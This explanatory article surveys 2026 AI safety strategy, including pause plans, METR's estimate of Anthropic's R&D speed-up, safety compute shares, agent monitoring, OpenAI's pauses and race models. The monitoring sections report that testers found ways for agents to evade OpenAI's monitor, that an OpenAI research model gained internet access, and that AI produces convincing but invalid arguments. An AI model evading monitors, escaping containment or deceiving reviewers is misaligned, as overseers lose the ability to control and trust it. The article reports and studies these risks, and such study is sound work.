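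Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and parts of the new scenario, thinks people should still prepare for Plan C. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) calls a global pause the best hope but argues against sacrificing the backup plan for a tiny improvement in the odds of a pause. In his version of the plan, companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as they keep their joint lead over the nearest careless competitor. If several careful companies are near the front, that lead may be longer than the first company's lead over the second.

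### How Plan A changes the relative rate

Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, so competition no longer limits the time available for alignment research. They declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training runs, while existing models stay in use. Most other countries join. Research restarts in 2030 under joint rules. Superintelligence would have arrived at about that time without the agreement, but instead arrives after 2040.

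*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, briefly describes the plan's four principles. Countries buy time by forbidding rapid advances through automated AI research. They publish frontier research, including how developers build, train and align their models, though customers' use of AI stays private. They let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. They also keep progress reversible, so that a breakdown of the deal would not leave everyone with the means to race.

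Plan A also has a threshold and a handoff. AI capabilities rise gradually until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and then developers pause. According to Hamamoto, people start to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over more and more to them in 2040. The pause at the threshold therefore lasts about five years, whereas a company under Plan C could pause for only a few months.

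A longer pause can make up for a smaller speedup from AI. If AI made alignment research only three times as fast, a five-year pause would yield 15 years of work at the old human pace. A company that paused for five months would need a 36-fold speedup to get as much done. Plan A mostly changes the relative rate by holding capabilities research back, so it doesn't require AI to be any better at alignment research than it is in the other plans.

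Lifland's estimates of the resources involved differ even more. Under Plan D, safety research gets 200 researcher-years and as much computing as 500,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips could do in a year. Under Plan A, it gets a million researcher-years and 200,000 times as much compute. The figures depend on the scenario's very fast economic growth, but a much smaller increase would still be large.

Publishing research should directly speed up alignment work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the benefit as learning what is scary and not doing it. Competitors and outside auditors could see how a company trained its models and point out a mistake or hidden loyalty that the company missed or concealed. They might also catch some of the errors that one company's staff and AI systems share.

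AI 2040 expresses some sympathy for the full halt in Plan S and says it might even be the better plan. It favors Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to collapse, perhaps within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have only old models to work with during the halt, so they would have made less safety progress by the time the race resumed. Plan A is meant to limit this problem by letting capabilities rise slowly for five years before the long pause.

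### Whether the deal would hold

Hamamoto summarises several weak points that Alexander lists in *Introducing Plan A*, his Astral Codex Ten post about the scenario. Alexander worries most that the deal would move too slowly and fall apart before achieving anything. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Technological progress would also undermine the deal, because verification fails once someone can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

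Some chips would escape the count from the beginning. Alexander puts the share at about 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute, and AI 2040 calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to turn that into a decisive advantage. The deal in the scenario lasts eleven years, which may leave little margin. Hidden compute might shrink over time as chips wear out and insiders change their minds or talk, but a government determined to cheat could also add to it.

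Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is about compute that everyone knows about. While the deal holds, countries keep building data centres and researchers keep publishing new algorithms. The international body that runs the deal bans the algorithms it considers too dangerous. The compute and the banned algorithms pile up like dry tinder. A country that broke the deal could combine them and perhaps have superintelligence within a week. Each year, more countries and companies could try this.

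AI 2040 proposes making new data centres easy to destroy, so that anyone who broke the deal would expect to lose the hardware. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new compute. Hamamoto describes a further safeguard in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize or destroy them. This deters open violations better than secret ones, because the other side has to notice a violation and respond within days. Even if the hardware were destroyed, people who had read the algorithms would still know them.

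Slower chip production would leave fewer chips in the world. One reader of the scenario suggested that a country that left the deal would then take much longer to resume the race. But hidden chips would give a larger advantage when everyone else has few. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which would hardly matter in a world full of data centres, might be a serious contender in a world without them.

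Readers also objected to publication because new techniques might make existing open models dangerous, since anyone can download and modify those models. They noted that publication can't be undone, which conflicts with the plan's emphasis on reversibility. The scenario tries to reduce the problem by steering progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. That helps only if researchers don't discover a dangerous shortcut anyway, because publication would spread it to everyone at once.

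### Whether the AI systems would be good enough at philosophy

Even if the deal holds until 2040, people then hand over to AI systems, which would have to settle questions on which philosophers disagree. For example, AI 2040 proposes a ban on torture in space settlements, but acknowledges that deciding what counts as torture may require a better account of which experiences are bad. One reader doubted that AI systems would be good enough at philosophy for such tasks.

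One of the authors replied that AI systems might be able to solve almost all of these problems, and that letting them try was basically the right approach. The author agreed that making them this good at philosophy could be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The team covers this most fully in the alignment roadmap, which assumes a far shorter lead. In Plan A, the team mostly relies on giving many people years to work with AI systems of roughly human ability, and hopes those people will make progress.

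More time would help, but it doesn't give researchers a way to recognise good philosophy. According to the roadmap, AI systems are good at producing arguments that look like valid philosophy but aren't. If researchers still could not tell the difference in 2040, a handoff under Plan A would depend on the same unchecked judgement as one under Plan C, although researchers under Plan A would be better able to delay it.

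In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to handoff as a goal. He writes that most AI companies know how little people want a handoff, but have no better plan and talk vaguely about doing something democratic. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Plan A lets people postpone the choice between these two options, whereas in Plan C they have to hand off before the lead runs out or accept that someone less careful will get there first.

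### A domestic version

The authors give Plan A at most a 15 percent chance, so they have also looked for measures that one country could adopt alone. Hamamoto describes proposals from August 2026 that would set the rate of alignment research relative to capabilities research by law. One would limit which AI systems companies may use to automate AI research, for instance to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would reserve minimum shares of each company's compute, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that outsiders can see.

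Those two shares would leave 5 percent for everything else, including capabilities research. This would roughly reverse the balance in Gan's scenario. Kokotajlo proposed a milder change when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to around 10 percent.

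The AI Futures Project calls these proposals tentative. It argues that they would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. But if China kept advancing on its own, the American companies would use up their lead, as they would in Plan C.

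## Research speed and safety effort at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed rules that would reserve part of a company's compute for safety. Such rules depend on figures that AI companies rarely publish. Anthropic released some in September, and in November the evaluation group METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Most of these figures concern capabilities research.

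### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

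Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x.

METR relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained points on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which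 could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure. For example, if half of past progress came from added compute and half from better algorithms, and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

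AI is probably the main cause of the acceleration, though METR is less confident about this. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff saw early signs of such contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

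Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the cofounder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The safety reason is serious, since publishing a faster training method would help every competitor. But it also means that Anthropic is likely to release less of the evidence of acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

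### When Anthropic's threshold was met

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR had previously doubted the company's evidence on this subject. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It found the staff survey behind the report too small and too vague, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

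Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

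METR published that review on November 5. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A safety policy that requires action at a fixed point therefore leaves a company a lot of room to decide when it has reached that point.

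### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

METR's estimate surprised the *AI 2027* team. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate, which would put the company five months ahead of the scenario. The team's forecasts had hardly changed in its August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, when even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

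The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line pointed to July or September 2027. Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to the versions that matched the 1.7 figure, gave even odds by February 2027, or somewhat later if the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and the METR report influenced the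 forecasters most. If METR's guess of 80 percent is too high, several of the forecasts are too early as a result.

Lifland and colleagues also wrote that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They could extrapolate capabilities from a trend, but their view of alignment is a judgement because nobody has published a comparable trend for it.

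### What Anthropic has disclosed about safety work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research.

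Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It used about 12 percent for AI-driven research and development, a figure that does not separate capabilities work from safety work. No comparable figure for OpenAI is public, and neither company has published the share of its research staff who work on alignment.

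*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If about half of that went to research, the proportion Kokotajlo cited to the Senate for leading companies, then safety's 6 percent of research compute would have been worth very roughly $300 million that quarter. That is about 3 percent of the company's total compute, less than the 5 percent in Gan's scenario.

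Anthropic cautioned that the 6 percent does not represent its total safety effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The point is fair while people do most of the thinking, because their work uses little compute. It gets weaker as AI takes over, since AI researchers need chips as well as their experiments, and a low share of compute would eventually mean a low share of research labour.

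Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. By August it was at least collaborating with people on more than 90 percent of the work, though it did none of it entirely alone. To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The two models may share blind spots, as Kim and colleagues found with models from the same company.

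METR had planned an outside check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### Why nobody can calculate the relative rate

Several figures suggest that AI has sped up work at Anthropic, but none measures alignment research separately. In October, staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had questioned an earlier survey that put the gain at four times, asking exactly what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

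Anthropic's page on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) has a less subjective figure, which is that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher produced. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

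| Figure | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12x | Staff's own work of any kind |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8x | All code contributors |
| Kwa's estimate | More than 2x | Researchers of any kind |
| METR's estimate | About 2x | Capabilities on well-specified tasks, all causes |
| Lifland and colleagues' estimate | 1.7x | Overall AI progress, AI's contribution only |
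| Alignment research | None published | |

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of roughly 1.7. If AI made alignment research 1.2 times as fast, its pace relative to capabilities research would be about 70 percent of what it was before the speed-up. If AI made it 3 times as fast, the figure would be about 180 percent. The public evidence is consistent with both, so nobody outside the company can tell whether alignment research is losing or gaining ground.

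The share of compute doesn't show whether alignment research is keeping pace with capabilities research, because it measures research inputs rather than results. The rule in *AI 2040*'s alignment roadmap doesn't show this either, because it covers only labour, while METR estimated the overall speed of progress. Anthropic could provide some of the missing evidence with fairly little effort by reporting its existing measures separately for alignment and capabilities teams, much as Chan and colleagues proposed. It would still need a way to measure alignment progress.

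### What present safety rests on

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In Carlsmith's terms, this would mean the capability frontier was still inside the safety range mainly because it had not yet moved far enough to leave it.

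This makes the pace of capabilities research more worrying. Good alignment methods might keep protecting a company as its models improve, at least for a while, but protection that depends on the models' weaknesses shrinks with every advance. METR thinks Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither.

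Anthropic's own figures show how heavily it has to rely on AI for monitoring. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. The blocking rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the system misses a lot, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

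OpenAI's monitoring had faults too. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on July 21. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. When the testing began, reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected systems in use, though METR has not confirmed this, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

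### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The second pause led to changes that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also adopted safety cases.

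These pauses are the clearest evidence that a leading company will give up some speed for safety without waiting for its competitors. They were short, about three and a half weeks in total, and the longer-lasting results were mostly better containment and oversight, which limit what a misaligned model can do but don't make it aligned. OpenAI stopped evaluations as well as training in September, so the pause may have delayed some alignment research on its best models. OpenAI began that pause in response to an incident, whereas the alignment roadmap in *AI 2040* calls for a pause at a planned level of capability, with the time set aside for safety research.

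### The commitment Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The main argument for doing so is that if a careful company stops alone, it soon falls behind and less careful companies set the pace. Bowman made a related argument in 2024 for staying near the frontier.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown and published a three-step plan. Anthropic says on its measurements page that it would expect the numbers to change if developers slowed down together. The company also plans to give independent evaluators working inside it access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

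On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Steven Pinker.

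The criticism is compatible with Anthropic's argument about competitors. If every careful company waits for the others to stop, none will, even if each would be willing to. But a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts the company. OpenAI paused without having publicly promised to, and it had earlier failed to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised.

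Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, the company's approach looks good to people who think alignment is hard but solvable with careful work, and grim to those who think it is much harder than that. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much alignment work the next models need.

### Tying capability limits to alignment progress

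In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a rule linking capabilities research to progress on alignment. The company's 2023 plan had no such rule. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models could become, and each company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model.

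Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures, which developers rarely share, and welcomed work on common measures. He wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight while so much about alignment remains uncertain. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

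Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under a limit on loss and still make its models much better at research. A limit on training compute would miss gains from better algorithms, which Kaplan reports have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

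The other half of Pachocki's rule looks harder to write because developers have several measures of capability to choose from but no agreed way to tell when they understand a model well enough. If they set a weak milestone for understanding, they could reach it on schedule without making much progress on alignment.

A simpler rule would cap the compute for capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips, with the chip-hours and details such as the user, model and data, and publish the totals. In an invented example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute without the cap. With the cap, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about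 6 percent.

A company under such a cap would have reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities work. If that proved too hard to enforce, they suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety research. Safety teams would then compete with capabilities teams for the same limited supply of chips, which could slow safety research proportionally more than capabilities research.

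### Cotra's proposal to redirect AI labour

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies should redirect AI labour from capabilities to safety in the decisive period when AI can do most research but people can still control it. AI labour is easier to redirect than human labour, because a company could give a hundred thousand copies of a model new instructions in a day but can't turn hundreds of engineers into alignment researchers in a week.

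If a company raised safety from 6 to 50 percent of its research compute and cut capabilities from 94 to 50 percent, the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research would rise about fourfold. This estimate assumes that both fields have to quadruple their compute to double their speed, as Gan assumes for capabilities. Safety research would become about 2.9 times as fast, and capabilities research would slow to about 73 percent of its former speed.

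Under the rule in the alignment roadmap, when AI makes capabilities labour 15 times as fast, the speedup in safety labour is 34 percent as large. A fourfold improvement in the safety speedup would more than close that gap. When capabilities labour is 100 times as fast, the figure is 16 percent, and a fourfold improvement would raise it to only about 63 percent. This crude calculation suggests that a company that redirects its AI labour to safety late may not catch up.

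Companies may well act too late, because it is hard to tell when the decisive time has come. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold in July, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold in November. At the pace that Lifland and colleagues forecast, four months would be much of the time available.

The decisive period is also when AI labour would be most valuable for capabilities research. A company that moved half of that labour to safety would give up its fastest progress just when its competitors were advancing fastest. Its leaders could always argue for waiting because the next generation of models would be better at alignment research, and at some stages they would be right.

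Even a willing company might have too little work for the extra AI systems. More chips would allow more experiments on problems that already have a good measure, but would not provide more people to choose new measures and judge research without a clear score. The company would have to find out beforehand how far it could trust AI systems with that work.

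## Whether racing determines the relative rate

Alignment research may fall behind capabilities research because competition leaves a company no time for it, or because it is hard to speed up and check, regardless of competition. If competition explains nearly all of the lag, a scenario writer only has to describe the race, since that determines the relative rate. Otherwise, the writer has to specify the relative rate separately.

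### A test for a separate variable

The relative rate is a separate variable if two futures could match in the number of developers, the competition between them and the speed of capabilities research, yet end differently because their relative rates differ.

In the earlier illustration, the next model needs 12 months of capabilities work and 12 months of alignment work at the old human pace. Suppose AI makes capabilities research 10 times as fast and the leading company is two months ahead, as OpenBrain is when *AI 2027* splits into two endings. If alignment research is 3 times as fast, the leader has to wait 2.8 months for the alignment work to finish and loses its lead. If it is 6 times as fast, the leader waits 0.8 months and stays ahead.

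The relative rate can therefore change the ending, but the reason the alignment multipliers differ also matters. If the leader in the better future gave alignment more chips because its rivals seemed less threatening, the two futures also differ in competition. The relative rate matters independently of competition only if the multipliers differ for another reason, for example because AI systems happened to learn the skills of alignment research earlier.

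Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven well-known stories of AI takeover in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021). Three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many, and what misaligned goals the systems have. They also list six more variables for thinking about such scenarios, including competitive pressures and how similar the AI systems are to each other.

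Their list does not include the relative rate, but some of their variables cover parts of it. Their speed variable covers the pace of capabilities progress. Competitive pressures, which they define as incentives to develop or deploy dangerous systems to stay competitive, account for much of why a company might neglect alignment. Their alignment variable describes the goals that systems end up with, so it reflects the result of alignment research but not its pace. They also discuss how "hackable" alignment is, meaning how far short-term fixes can solve it. This affects how much alignment work each model needs.

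The relative rate would fit best among the six additional variables. It would matter mainly in the slower stories, because nobody has time to use AI for alignment research when a single system becomes superintelligent almost overnight. One of the slower stories, by Paul Christiano, already includes the relative rate. In it, people keep patching AI systems that have learned to make things look good, and AI progress speeds up while people still don't know how to train systems that really help them.

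### A race in which safety costs speed

The simplest formal argument that racing is the cause dates from 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
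- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If the team wins, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
- Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Enmity e, between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Or the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

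s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants as much safety as possible without provoking the runner-up, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise the safety level to 0.6 and cut the risk to 40 percent.

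The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the risk averaged over random draws of capability. The results below use an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a close race more likely. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ ÷ (n + 1). When μ is 2, that gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. However, when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, only weak teams gamble, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be weak.

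Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. A team that knows a rival is right behind it cuts safety to almost nothing. Without any information, it chooses a level of safety that suits the average case.

In this model, once the technology is given, the race alone determines the balance between safety and speed, but only because the model leaves out the research. Every team knows exactly how safe its AI is, and a team without rivals would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also think that technology largely determines μ. With two teams, public capabilities and the same level of enmity, lowering μ from 2 to 1 would raise the risk from 42 to 67 percent.

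### How companies can spend safety gains on speed

Competition can also cancel some of the benefit of better alignment research. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of the trade-off between safety and performance by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In a hypothetical example, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but a few years later the systems that companies release are as risky as before.

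A safety breakthrough can fail to reduce risk if each company uses it to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may also take more risks, but they usually keep part of the safety benefit, whereas competition between AI companies can eliminate all of it. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may already have had such an effect, by making models reliable enough that companies felt comfortable releasing more capable ones.

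The exception is a company so close to its maximum performance that going further would be prohibitively expensive. It can't use safety improvements to gain performance, so the risk falls. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already near that limit. Somewhat careful companies still have room to improve performance, so only large safety improvements are sure to make them safer.

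Another of Gan's models of automated research estimates how much of a gain in safety would be lost to competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as they go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A number called the safety yield sets how much safety knowledge each month of research adds. At the model's starting values, the companies race through this period in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

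If the safety yield were 25 percent higher and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But they would raise the share of their compute spent on capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields Gan tried, faster racing offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

The model makes it possible to change competition and the safety yield one at a time:

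| Change to the starting case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Safety yield a quarter lower | 89% |
| Safety yield doubled | 44% |
| Two companies instead of three | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 81% |
| No reward for arriving early | 12% |
| Common rule on capabilities research | 6% |

Changing the safety yield alone changes the ending, so it counts as a separate variable here. Competition has a larger effect in this table. A common rule that sets the same research share for every company extends the period from 18 months to 69. But the extra months help only because safety research is productive. If the safety yield were zero, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even companies under a common rule would choose against it.

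Gan's figures describe a scenario, and the 75 percent starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan holds safety's share of compute at 5 percent, so competition can't take resources away from safety in the main results. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed.

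Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed. If they all raised safety's share of compute to 25 percent, they would also race faster, and the risk would be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

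### When the relative rate decides whether companies race

The relative rate can also influence racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate that neither company can influence. Disaster is possible only while the more capable company's AI is above the threshold, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

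The companies may race at top speed forever, or they may pace themselves, which means letting the threshold and each other catch up. Which of these is stable depends on how fast the threshold moves. If the rate of disaster is constant above the threshold, racing is stable up to a certain rate and pacing is stable from a lower one:

racing is stable if disaster rate ≤ (1 − g) × α

pacing is stable if disaster rate ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

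Here g is the speed of the safety threshold as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how strongly it shrinks with its rival's. As an illustration, let α be 2, β be 1 and the disaster rate be 0.3:

| Speed of the safety threshold (g) | Pacing is stable from | Racing is stable up to | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
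| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

The companies are the same in every row, but when safety advances faster, a company gives up less growth by waiting for it, so waiting becomes worthwhile. In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, and neither can bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. If the risk starts at zero and grows slowly as AI gets further above the threshold, racing can stay stable even when safety advances almost at the companies' top speed.

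Neither *Racing to the Precipice* nor Fudenberg and Koh's model can settle what determines the relative rate, because each assumes an answer. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a choice, while Fudenberg and Koh assume its pace is outside the companies' control. Another difficulty is that every model of this kind needs values for how good or bad the possible outcomes are. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) studies whether to let AI start improving itself when another party faces the same choice, and argues that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

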